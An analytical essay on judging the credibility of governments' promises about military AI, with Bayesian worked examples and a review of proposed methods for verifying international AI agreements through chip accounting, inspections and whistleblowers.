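These cases cannot show how often armed forces break their governments' promises, because nearly all of them became famous when something went wrong and somebody found out. Kept promises attract little attention. France moved its nuclear tests underground after its statements of 1974, for example, but few people outside international law remember the promise. Leaving out kept promises makes armies look less reliable than they are, while leaving out undiscovered breaches has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

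Some agreements between Washington and Moscow were successes. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai cites a finding by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that the two countries complied with some of their arms treaties partly because each expected to be punished if it cheated dramatically, even though the treaties had no formal means of enforcement.

*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the ban on biological weapons. It points out that Iraq and South Africa also had secret programmes, and recommends that the United States talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Three known violators in a treaty that now has more than 180 members are a poor basis for an estimate in either direction. Most members never wanted germ weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence about governments that did. The best comparison would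 be with states whose armed forces still wanted a weapon when their government gave it up. The United States in 1969 does not fit, because the Pentagon had asked for the review that led to the decision.

The famous cases are more useful for judging evidence than for judging armies, because they help readers estimate how likely a denial, a doctrine or an invitation to inspectors would be if the promise were false.

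### What observers pay attention to

Observers tend not to ask that question. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist then at Princeton, examines how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions. It covers Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

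She tested three explanations. If observers follow signalling theory, their views should change after costly acts such as an invasion or an arms treaty. If they judge by military strength, their views should change with the size of the other side's forces. Her own explanation was selective attention, in which leaders notice vivid personal experience and whatever fits their expectations, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are trained to count. She checked whether judgements changed when each kind of evidence changed, and whether officials cited that evidence when they explained their judgements.

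Selective attention best explained the records. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted the private assurances that Adolf Hitler gave him in 1938, although some of his ministers pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet intentions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, kept his old view despite Gorbachev's major concessions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still saw the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

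Intelligence agencies made a different mistake. Britain's military chiefs counted German forces and estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American estimates were sometimes circular, because analysts projected future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions and then inferred intentions from the projections. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled having to allow that the president might understand Brezhnev better than Turner's analysts did, because Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not.

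Yarhi-Milo did not test whether the observers were right about their adversaries, and all her observers were democracies judging dictatorships. She calls reliance on personal impressions extremely risky, and Baker's trust in Shevardnadze is a good example. Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability, describes how people should reason, but her findings suggest that leaders often don't follow it.

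### Noise inside the government that makes the promise

Contradictory statements can also come from a government that is trying to be honest. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) calls this problem transmission noise, which occurs when officials alter a leader's meaning as they turn it into words or actions. Using documents from six countries, the paper compares India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, before and after India reformed how its leaders and ministries worked together. In 1962, when contact between leaders and ministries was poor, India's confusing signals led Beijing to misjudge its intentions and contributed to the outbreak of war. Clearer signals in 1965 helped India and Pakistan reach an understanding at Tashkent the following year. India was a democracy both times, but its prime minister and opponent had changed by 1965, so the reforms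 may not account for the whole difference.

Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, has also studied how these links affect leaders' own judgement. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) distinguishes three arrangements. In an integrated system, ministries inform the leader and challenge one another's reports. In a siloed system, each ministry reports to the leader but shares little with the others. In a fragmented system, the leader is largely cut off from the ministries. Jost examined China's security crises from 1949 to 2012 and found that these arrangements helped explain most of the miscalculations.

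He describes two of the crises in ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*. In 1962 Mao Zedong feared an invasion from Taiwan. Diplomats and generals discussed the threat together, and the Foreign Ministry used its channel to the Americans in Warsaw to learn that Washington would not support an attack. Mao held back. By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had destroyed most of his links to the ministries. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting Moscow to back down, but it escalated.

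Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War* extends the comparison to 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. According to Mastro's (2025) review, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, states with integrated systems more often achieved their goals in crises, and the type of system predicted results better than whether the state was a democracy. Jost also finds that leaders often choose worse systems deliberately, because well-informed officials can threaten them. Mastro objects that officials may lack good information themselves, and that leaders can misread accurate reports. Her criticism fits Yarhi-Milo's evidence well.

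Jost told ChinaTalk that Xi probably inherited a siloed system and tightened his direct control of the PLA through the Central Military Commission, so the military can send him information that no civilian body has checked. He stressed that outsiders have little evidence about how Xi makes decisions. If he is right, an observer should give less weight to both of the conflicting Chinese statements. The Foreign Ministry probably knows little about the PLA's plans, so its assurances are weaker evidence that China will keep the promise. But poor coordination could also produce a harsh military article when Xi does intend to keep it, so the article is not strong evidence of bad faith.

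He suggested that talking to Xi directly may be one of the few ways to correct a misunderstanding in Beijing, since officials filter everything else that reaches him. Yarhi-Milo's work gives reason for caution about using the same meeting to judge Xi's intentions. An American president could usefully explain a drone exercise to Xi in person, but should not conclude from Xi's manner that the PLA will keep a person in charge of its drones.

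A promise is also better evidence of a leader's own position when he was closely involved in making it. Malis and Thrall (2025) argue that American diplomats act more independently when domestic politics takes up the president's time. They combine records of embassy staff with data on more than 5,000 bilateral US agreements since 1989. If they are right, a text that diplomats negotiated while the president was distracted is better evidence of what the State Department wanted than of what the president will insist on when the Pentagon objects.

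### A calculation in odds

Bayes's rule can combine these judgements. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. For each piece of evidence, the observer multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probability that the claim is true is the final odds divided by one plus those odds.

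Suppose a state has promised that a person will approve every drone strike, and we want to judge the claim that its armed forces will comply for the next three years. The numbers below are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the forces will comply | Probability if they will not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 | 50% |
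| Foreign ministry's pledge | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Contrary military doctrine | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Then a published military order | 40% | 10% | 4 | 2.44 | 71% |
| Or, instead of the order, access for inspectors | 50% | 5% | 10 | 6.11 | 86% |

The pledge is very weak evidence of compliance because most governments would make it whatever their army planned. The doctrine is stronger evidence against it, but an army that will comply might still publish aggressive doctrine half the time, to worry an enemy or win funding. Together they leave the chance of compliance at 38 per cent, which is well short of proof that the promise is false.

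An order is stronger evidence, since officers have to act on it and foreigners can quote it back to them. It is not conclusive, because a government could issue it for show and subordinates could ignore it, as Gordon did at the CIA. Access for inspectors deserves a ratio of 10 only if they can visit military sites. In 1992 Russia offered free access to non-military sites, which a cheating army could accept much more easily. If cheating states would make such a limited offer 30 per cent of the time and honest states 50 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the chance of compliance is only about 50 per cent.

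Even odds are only a convenient starting point. Allison's work suggests starting lower when a promise requires an army to stop something it already does, and higher when the army never wanted the weapon. The observer should also settle what the promise covers before estimating anything. China's proposed ban, for example, applies only to weapons with all five traits. PLA writing about faster drone swarms would be about equally likely whether or not the PLA meant to respect the ban, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

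Missing evidence counts if the observer had reason to expect it. With the same figures, 60 per cent of complying states and 90 per cent of the others would publish no order, so the lack of one lowers the estimated chance of compliance from 38 to 29 per cent. In a secretive state, perhaps 5 per cent of armies that mean to comply and 2 per cent of the rest would publish an order, so the lack of one lowers the estimate only to 37 per cent. The lack of a public order on the November 2026 understanding is therefore stronger evidence of non-compliance in Washington, where the main directive on autonomous weapons is public, than in Beijing.

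### Why repeated assurances are not independent evidence

Multiplying ratios works only if each one measures what the new evidence adds to the evidence already counted. MIRI's list of encouraging Chinese statements on AI has thirteen entries. If each had a ratio of 1.1 and all were independent, together they would raise even odds to 78 per cent. A published military order, with its ratio of 4, would raise them only slightly further, to 80 per cent.

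But the entries overlap a good deal. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears in four of them, and once Xi has endorsed human control, ministries will repeat it whether or not the PLA intends to comply. The first statement may deserve a factor of 1.1, but later ones deserve a factor very close to 1. The Soviet denials of 1990 were an extreme case, because officials from several bodies wrote them together in Zaikov's office. A second statement adds evidence if the speaker had separate knowledge and could have said something else. A vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission who endorsed human control would count for more than a tenth diplomat who did so.

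The same discount applies to alarming statements. Ten PLA Daily articles that call for speed may all follow one instruction from the propaganda department, and an observer who multiplies by 0.56 for each article will become almost certain of bad faith because of a single decision. Strong evidence can overlap too. Treating the order and the inspections as independent would give 96 per cent, but a government willing to issue a false order is probably also more willing than most cheats to stage an inspection. If such a government would stage one 20 per cent of the time, and an honest government that had issued the order would admit inspectors 60 per cent of the time, the inspections multiply the odds by only 3 and the result is 88 per cent.

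### Objections to discounting pledges

The ratios are guesses, but changing them shows which ones matter. If complying armies publish contrary doctrine 70 per cent of the time and non-complying armies 80 per cent, the estimate before any order or inspection is 49 per cent. If the figures are 30 and 90, it is 27 per cent. Once inspectors are admitted, the two estimates become 91 and 79 per cent. They are closer together because good evidence makes the result depend less on the weak guesses.

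The starting point matters more. Dodge and Hochberg believe that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law holds Washington to the rules. Someone who agreed might start at 5 per cent, and would reach only 24 per cent even after China admitted inspectors. On that view, a Chinese signature might even be slight evidence against compliance. The Soviet record gives their argument some support. But a government that planned to ignore its promises would have little reason to narrow them so carefully, as China's diplomats did with the five traits, or to refuse a promise on satellite tests. Beijing seems to expect some harm from breaking its word, so 5 per cent looks too low.

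Dodge and Hochberg also think inspectors could not verify an AI agreement, because the same model can do civilian and military work. The R Street Institute says honest AI research would look the same as a violation. If they are right, the ratio for inspection falls from 10 towards 1 and the estimate stays near 38 per cent. Evidence about inspection methods can help settle this disagreement, because it is about what inspectors could see.

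Military officers might object that doctrine is a poor guide to orders, because it describes the wars officers imagine, while a drone operator follows the rules in force that day. This is largely true, which is why the example assumes that half of complying armies would publish contrary doctrine. Anyone who thinks doctrine is even weaker evidence can move its ratio closer to 1. That moves the estimate back towards the starting point, but gives no reason to trust the diplomats more.

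Distrust may also cause a promise to be broken, because dismissing a sincere promise gives the other side's generals an argument for breaking it. Yarhi-Milo found that hawks could read even costly reassurance as a trick. One answer is to separate what a government believes from what it does. An alert line, for instance, might bring a gain of 4 if the other side used it honestly and a loss of 1 if it did not. The line is worth having whenever the chance of honesty is above 20 per cent, so 38 per cent is enough. Giving up a weapon might bring a gain of 1 if the other side complied and a loss of 4 if it cheated, so it would require a chance above 80 per cent. In the example, inspections would raise the chance above that level, but a published order alone would not.

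The estimate should also account for how a government's response could change the other side's behaviour. If restraint by one side would raise the other's chance of complying from 38 to 55 per cent, a government considering restraint should use 55 per cent. That would still be too low to justify giving up the weapon, but high enough to justify a step where the possible gain and loss are equal, such as a short pause in testing.

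The last objection is that a weak ministry's pledge may help its allies inside the state. The Soviet Foreign Ministry's draft of January 1990 shows that such allies can exist and can lose quickly. Carcelli (2023), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements*, studied a related case, a 2001 agreement in which donor governments promised to stop requiring recipients to spend aid on the donor's own goods. Comparing agencies and countries before and after the agreement, she found that agencies run by officials who cared about development complied more than others. Countries that gave aid through one or two agencies also complied more than countries that spread it across many. She explains the difference between countries by arguing that supporters of an agreement who all work in one agency are isolated and have little influence over the rest.

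Foreign aid is very different from weapons, and the result does not show that pledges are useless to reformers. It does suggest that a pledge supported only by diplomats will do little inside an army. A foreign government can welcome such a pledge warmly, which gives the diplomats something to show at home, while privately giving it little weight as evidence, with a ratio of 1.1. It could help more by asking for military officers to attend the talks. According to the R Street Institute, Beijing sent Foreign Ministry officials without technical expertise to the AI discussions with the Biden administration, so any sympathy the Americans won there was among diplomats rather than officers.

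## Verifying an AI agreement that covers military and security organs

In the worked example with invented odds, inspectors' access to military sites raised the chance that an army would keep its promise about drones more than anything else did. The main European legal texts on AI do not address such access because they exclude the armed forces.

### Rules that stop at the barracks gate

*Article 2* of the European Union's 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private drone makers as well as defence ministries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026 but kept this exemption.

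Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, widens the gap to include systems that a company sells for civilian use and an army later adopts. The army's use falls outside the act even if the system is unchanged, according to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The legal reasons, according to *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states and that public international law already governs defence policy.

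International law has not yet settled the matter either. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty on AI and human rights that countries outside Europe can also join. Article 3 excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect human rights law. The European Commission (2025) attributes the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps the organisation out of military affairs.

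Governments adopted these exemptions openly and for respectable reasons, but they are hard to limit. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security, which the EU act exempts, is difficult to separate from public security, which it covers. Police scanning faces at a railway station may be looking for pickpockets or terrorists, and the government makes the initial decision about which purpose applies.

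Norland could sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty, report faithfully on its hospitals and tax offices, and still let its army deploy a drone that chooses its own targets. The treaty's periodic reports would not mention the drone, since they describe only what a government does to apply the treaty. Norland's signature would not be evidence about its army, because Norland would have signed regardless of the army's plans.

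The Biological Weapons Convention obliges each member to prevent banned weapons work anywhere under its control, including in its general staff, but it has no inspectors. An AI agreement meant to bind armies would need a similar obligation that names the armed forces, the intelligence services and their contractors, and a way to check that they comply.

### Why AI resists inspection

Political scientists who compared 24 weapon technologies attribute many failures of arms control to two features of the technology. One is how hard it is to tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The other is how widely armies and economies use the technology. Inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces, but inspectors who can open any satellite learn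 a great deal.

Negotiators have reached agreements when only one of these problems was present. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections because spies could count battleships, and governments admit inspectors to enrichment plants because nuclear technology has few other uses. Where both problems occur, as with cyber weapons, drones and space weapons, agreements have almost always failed. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't one.

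The same model can summarise hospital records or intercepted phone calls, and armies are putting AI into everything from supply to targeting. On this account, limits on military AI will fail even if governments want them, and governments would do better to restrict what armies do with AI than what they own. The drawback of restricting use is that nobody would learn of a violation until after the harm.

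This forecast may be too pessimistic, because it treats AI mainly as software. Training the most capable models also takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. In that respect a large training run resembles uranium enrichment, and most proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely on this similarity.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe the underlying difficulty as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that it helps the other side win a war. In their model, a deal without inspections holds only if

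δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheat risks losing, and the right side is what it can hope to gain. λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal that the other side can withdraw as punishment, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under that punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight a state gives to the future.

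Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is close to 1, S is 10, G is 50, k is 0.5 and the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success. The deal holds if the other side would detect cheating at least 39 per cent of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 94 per cent. Military AI may be closer to the second case, since an army can copy a finished civilian model onto its own network in hours.

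Inspections make violations easier to detect, but they can also expose the host government to spying by its enemies. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his life. The inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while it was helping his enemies, and the Iraqi office responsible for concealing weapons also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons work.

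An intelligence agency's data centre would present the same problem as the palaces. The chips that could train a forbidden model may also be sorting intercepted calls, and a foreign inspector who read their memory might learn whom the agency was listening to. An honest agency would therefore refuse such an inspection as firmly as a dishonest one. The method of checking has to be one that an honest agency could accept, because otherwise the other side will learn nothing from a refusal.

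### Declaring chips and data centres

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at RAND, describe a system in which organisations would confidentially declare their large groups of AI chips and what they use them for. They count a job as large if it occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. A verifier would then check four things: that each declared job took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large job, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. A cheat would need to defeat only one of these checks, presumably the weakest.

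The last of these checks is likely to be the weakest for an army, because an army already has guarded land, secret budgets and a lawful reason to keep people out. Generals may also object that a list of data centres would give an enemy its targets. Baker and colleagues reply that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But satellites could already see many of those bases, just as they saw the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the missiles deterred attack in a way that a building full of computers cannot. A better answer is that a very large data centre needs so much power and cooling that a rival will probably find it anyway.

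In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, which makes any single building less important, and the chips come from a short supply chain. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed access. Future chips might report their own location by timing signals to servers in known places, although an intelligence service that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location.

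Counting chips is the check that an army could most easily accept, because the number of chips in a room reveals little about what soldiers do with them. Its main weakness is that a state could hide chips it bought before the agreement. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million of its H100 chips in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Five thousand of them, about one in 400, would be enough for a large secret project. A state could give that many to its intelligence service before signing and honestly declare the rest. A country that makes its own chips would also have to admit monitors to its factories.

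In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the upper threshold but only a week to reach the lower one. An army could comply only by moving its larger computers into buildings that foreigners monitor, so the limit would severely restrict any military or security service that wanted to run big models in secret.

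### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. For that, Baker and colleagues list six separate sources of evidence, which they call layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

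Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could record the chip's work. Another chip feature, Confidential Computing, isolates a computation so that two parties can test a model without seeing each other's data. A verifier could ask whether a model broke a rule and get only a yes or no. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break existing versions of these features, and a verifier would have little reason to trust chips that the suspected country designed.

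The external devices avoid that problem because the verifier can supply them. A tap copies the traffic between chips, and a sensor estimates how hard each chip is working. The verifier then repeats a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and adds up the computing hours. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of the computing, too little remains for a secret training run.

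An army would find most of these verification methods harder to accept than a company would. Taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key, and armies routinely encrypt their traffic. Repeating the work to check it means giving someone the data, which at an intelligence service might include agents' reports. Scher and Thiergart think a team could design and test one type of secure processor, fitted beside existing chips, in under two years. It could enforce the rules directly and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Few generals would install a device that a rival had helped approve in computers they expected to need in a war. The American judges who upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic worried about a model shutting down during an operation, and a chip that could shut down mid-operation would worry them more.

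Limiting the connections between chips suits military sites best because it requires the least information about what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can still run a finished model and send out its text, but it can't efficiently join other groups to train a large new one. Inspectors would have to see the cables and return now and then to check them, but they wouldn't need to read any code.

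Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined state could probably evade the technical layers of verification until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart expect most of their methods to need years of development. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on site inspections and on people disclosing what they know.

### Inspectors and the Chemical Weapons Convention

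The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a treaty can cover military property. It has no military exemption, and its inspectors have watched armies destroy their stockpiles. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host cannot refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

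The host has some protection. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and has up to 108 hours after they land to let them inside the perimeter. Managed access rules let it remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. If it keeps the inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there.

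No government has ever used this right to demand an inspection. Britain accused the Russian state of poisoning Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, but did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory. A government that demands an inspection may reveal what its spies know, and it is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. The right may still deter some cheating, since a general can't be sure that nobody will use it, but after almost thirty years without a request he could reasonably expect that nobody will.

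The delay before inspectors enter a site would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. Nerve agents leave traces in drains and walls, but a technician can delete a model in minutes. Thousands of chips are much harder to remove while inspectors watch the gates, so a challenge inspection could check a chip count but would be a poor way to find a forbidden program.

Managed access also works better when inspectors have an instrument that can answer one narrow question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without opening either missile. The paper notes that no comparable instrument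 exists for AI systems, because researchers cannot yet examine a network's inner workings and reach conclusions that other experts would all accept. Without one, a host can plausibly claim that any closer look would reveal secrets, as the Russian laboratories did in the 1990s.

Routine inspections avoid some of the embarrassment of an accusation because neither side has to allege a violation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement could copy the quota and let each side choose among the other's data centres, including those on bases. Visiting once a year would not be often enough, however, because the fastest construction of a leading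 AI data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

Baker and colleagues treat inspections only as a supplement, because a state might hide its chips underwater, underground or in a building that seems to have another purpose. Scher and Thiergart value inspections more and argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Access solves much of the problem at known bases but doesn't help with bases that inspectors have no reason to visit.

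### Spies and insiders

Intelligence collection is the verification layer that depends least on the host's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, and suggest that smaller countries could rely on Washington and Beijing to watch each other. An agreement can make intelligence collection easier. The 1972 treaty on missile defences barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them, and an AI agreement could similarly forbid hiding a data centre's power lines and cooling equipment.

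Military secrecy makes intelligence less reliable as well as harder to collect. American agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and according to Coe and Vaynman they based this almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not trouble the agencies because Iraq was good at hiding things. Analysts watching a closed PLA or Pentagon site could make the same mistake. They should decide beforehand what they would expect to see if no violation were taking place there, because otherwise they will treat a lack of evidence as confirmation of what they already believe.

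Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites miss. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and would regularly meet the verifiers in person. They could report anonymously and might receive money. Interviews would add a check on employees who did not intend to reveal anything. The researchers rate the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as unclear. The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and that of interviews depends on whether those people can lie without getting caught.

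Company AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Suppose each person who knew of a violation had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 287 such people, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. At Vector, the Soviet virus institute, only 30 employees were cleared to know the purpose of the work, and with 30 people the chance falls to 26 per cent. If close surveillance by secret police cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report would be 3 per cent. AI that takes over more of the engineering would further reduce the number of people involved, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

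In most countries, a soldier who tells a foreign inspector about a secret computer commits a serious crime. An agreement that relies on military whistleblowers would therefore have to oblige each government to change its secrecy laws. A very narrow exception would be the easiest to pass. It might let staff at an army data centre answer only one question, such as whether the building holds more chips than the declaration lists.

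### A civilian data centre with a military tenant

Suppose Norland has joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. A Norland company declares a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips and leases 3,200 of them to the defence ministry. The company opens its own part to the verifiers, but the ministry refuses to open the leased part because it handles secret work.

At a million billion operations a second per chip, a forbidden run takes about 278,000 chip-hours, so the ministry's chips could finish it in less than four days. In a month the ministry would have 2.3 million unchecked chip-hours, enough for eight such runs. If the agreement exempted military customers, the company could also avoid the limit by training its own model in the ministry's name. Exempting a sixth of the building would therefore make the checks on the rest almost useless.

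Full accounting would help only if it were very precise. The whole building supplies 14.4 million chip-hours a month, so sensors with an error of 2 per cent could miss 288,000 of them, enough for one forbidden run. Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to work on thousands of chips over several months partly because smaller jobs can go undetected within such margins of error. Verifying a threshold as low as 10^24 would take more than sensors.

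The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose could help here. Norland could use them to divide the ministry's chips into 25 groups of 128. A single group would need 90 days to complete a forbidden run. A group of 32 would need almost a year, but it would be too small to run some of the largest models well. Inspectors could examine the cables while screens hid everything else in the room, a form of managed access that a reasonable ministry could grant.

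The company could also provide evidence, because a landlord can measure each group's electricity use and data traffic without reading the data. The ministry might object that reporting a sudden rise in its computing could warn an enemy of an attack. Reporting monthly totals a few weeks late would address most of that objection. It would also delay the discovery of a violation, so the two sides would have to negotiate the length of the delay.

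The ministry might then prefer to move its work to its own bunker. If the rules applied only to declared commercial buildings, Norland's army would have a reason to hide its work. The rules would have to cover the chips wherever they went, so that 3,200 chips leaving the company's building had to appear on someone else's declaration.

None of this would stop the ministry from renting a finished civilian model and using it to choose targets, because the agreement in this example limits only training. Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, the same model could be regulated when a hospital uses it and exempt when the ministry does.

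### Promises about human control

Nothing the US and Chinese governments have published shows Trump and Xi discussing limits on AI training. According to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which gives inspectors much less to examine than a training limit would. A single software setting may determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, so an army could show inspectors a drone that waits and change the setting after they leave.

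Limits on computing would not help much either. Baker and colleagues say their scheme could be used to restrict military models, but add that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow applications. Recognising a tank in drone video takes far less computing than training a large language model, and an army could do it on a few chips in an ordinary office. A treaty could therefore cap the world's largest training runs and still leave every autonomous weapon in service.

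Inspectors might examine drone records showing who approved each strike and when. A rival could learn from these records how an army fights, and the army could forge them. A nuclear power would be even less willing to open its command system to inspectors to prove that a person makes the final decision. The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons therefore concerns the computers that both governments least want foreigners to see.

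Conduct in war would be better evidence. If one operator's drones hit 20 separate targets in two seconds, that person can't have examined each one, whatever the records show. This fits the advice to govern behaviour rather than possession, but it has the same drawback, since the clearest evidence would come only after people had died.

A promise of human control can still be useful, since officers who believe in it may refuse an order to break it. But an observer cannot count on learning of a violation in time. Governments that want a promise they can check would have to choose one less directly connected to killing, such as a limit on chips or training, and persuade their armies to accept it.

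### Trump's offer on biological weapons

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had rejected the last serious proposal for inspections in 2001. Russia, which the State Department accuses of running an illegal biological weapons programme, called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment.

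Specialists disagreed about how useful AI would be, but none expected it to fill the gap in the convention by itself. Software can search scientific papers and other open sources for signs of a hidden programme, but it can't examine purchases and experiments that an army never makes public. An American program that searched every Russian journal would still not reveal what happens in the Defence Ministry's institute at Sergiyev Posad.

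AI would be more useful inside a closed site. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might one day examine confidential material, report only whether it found a violation, and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. Scher and Thiergart also consider a system that both sides trust, but warn that it would require favourable technical progress. Trust would be the main obstacle. If the model were American, a Russian general would suspect that it was copying his files, and an American general would suspect that the Russians had learned how to fool it.

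Trump's statement was better evidence than Russia's praise, because American presidents had avoided such promises for more than two decades. But it committed no agency to anything. The people who would have to let a verification system in include those who run American defensive research, and the need to protect secret defensive projects was one reason the United States refused in 2001. An offer to test the system first at an American military laboratory would have shown that the people running that research agreed.

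Fluegel saw the speech as a political opening that diplomats should use quickly, whatever its technical merits. He suggested giving poorer countries AI tools to help them report on their biological work. He wrote on 4 December 2025 that the administration had taken no further action and might drop the idea.
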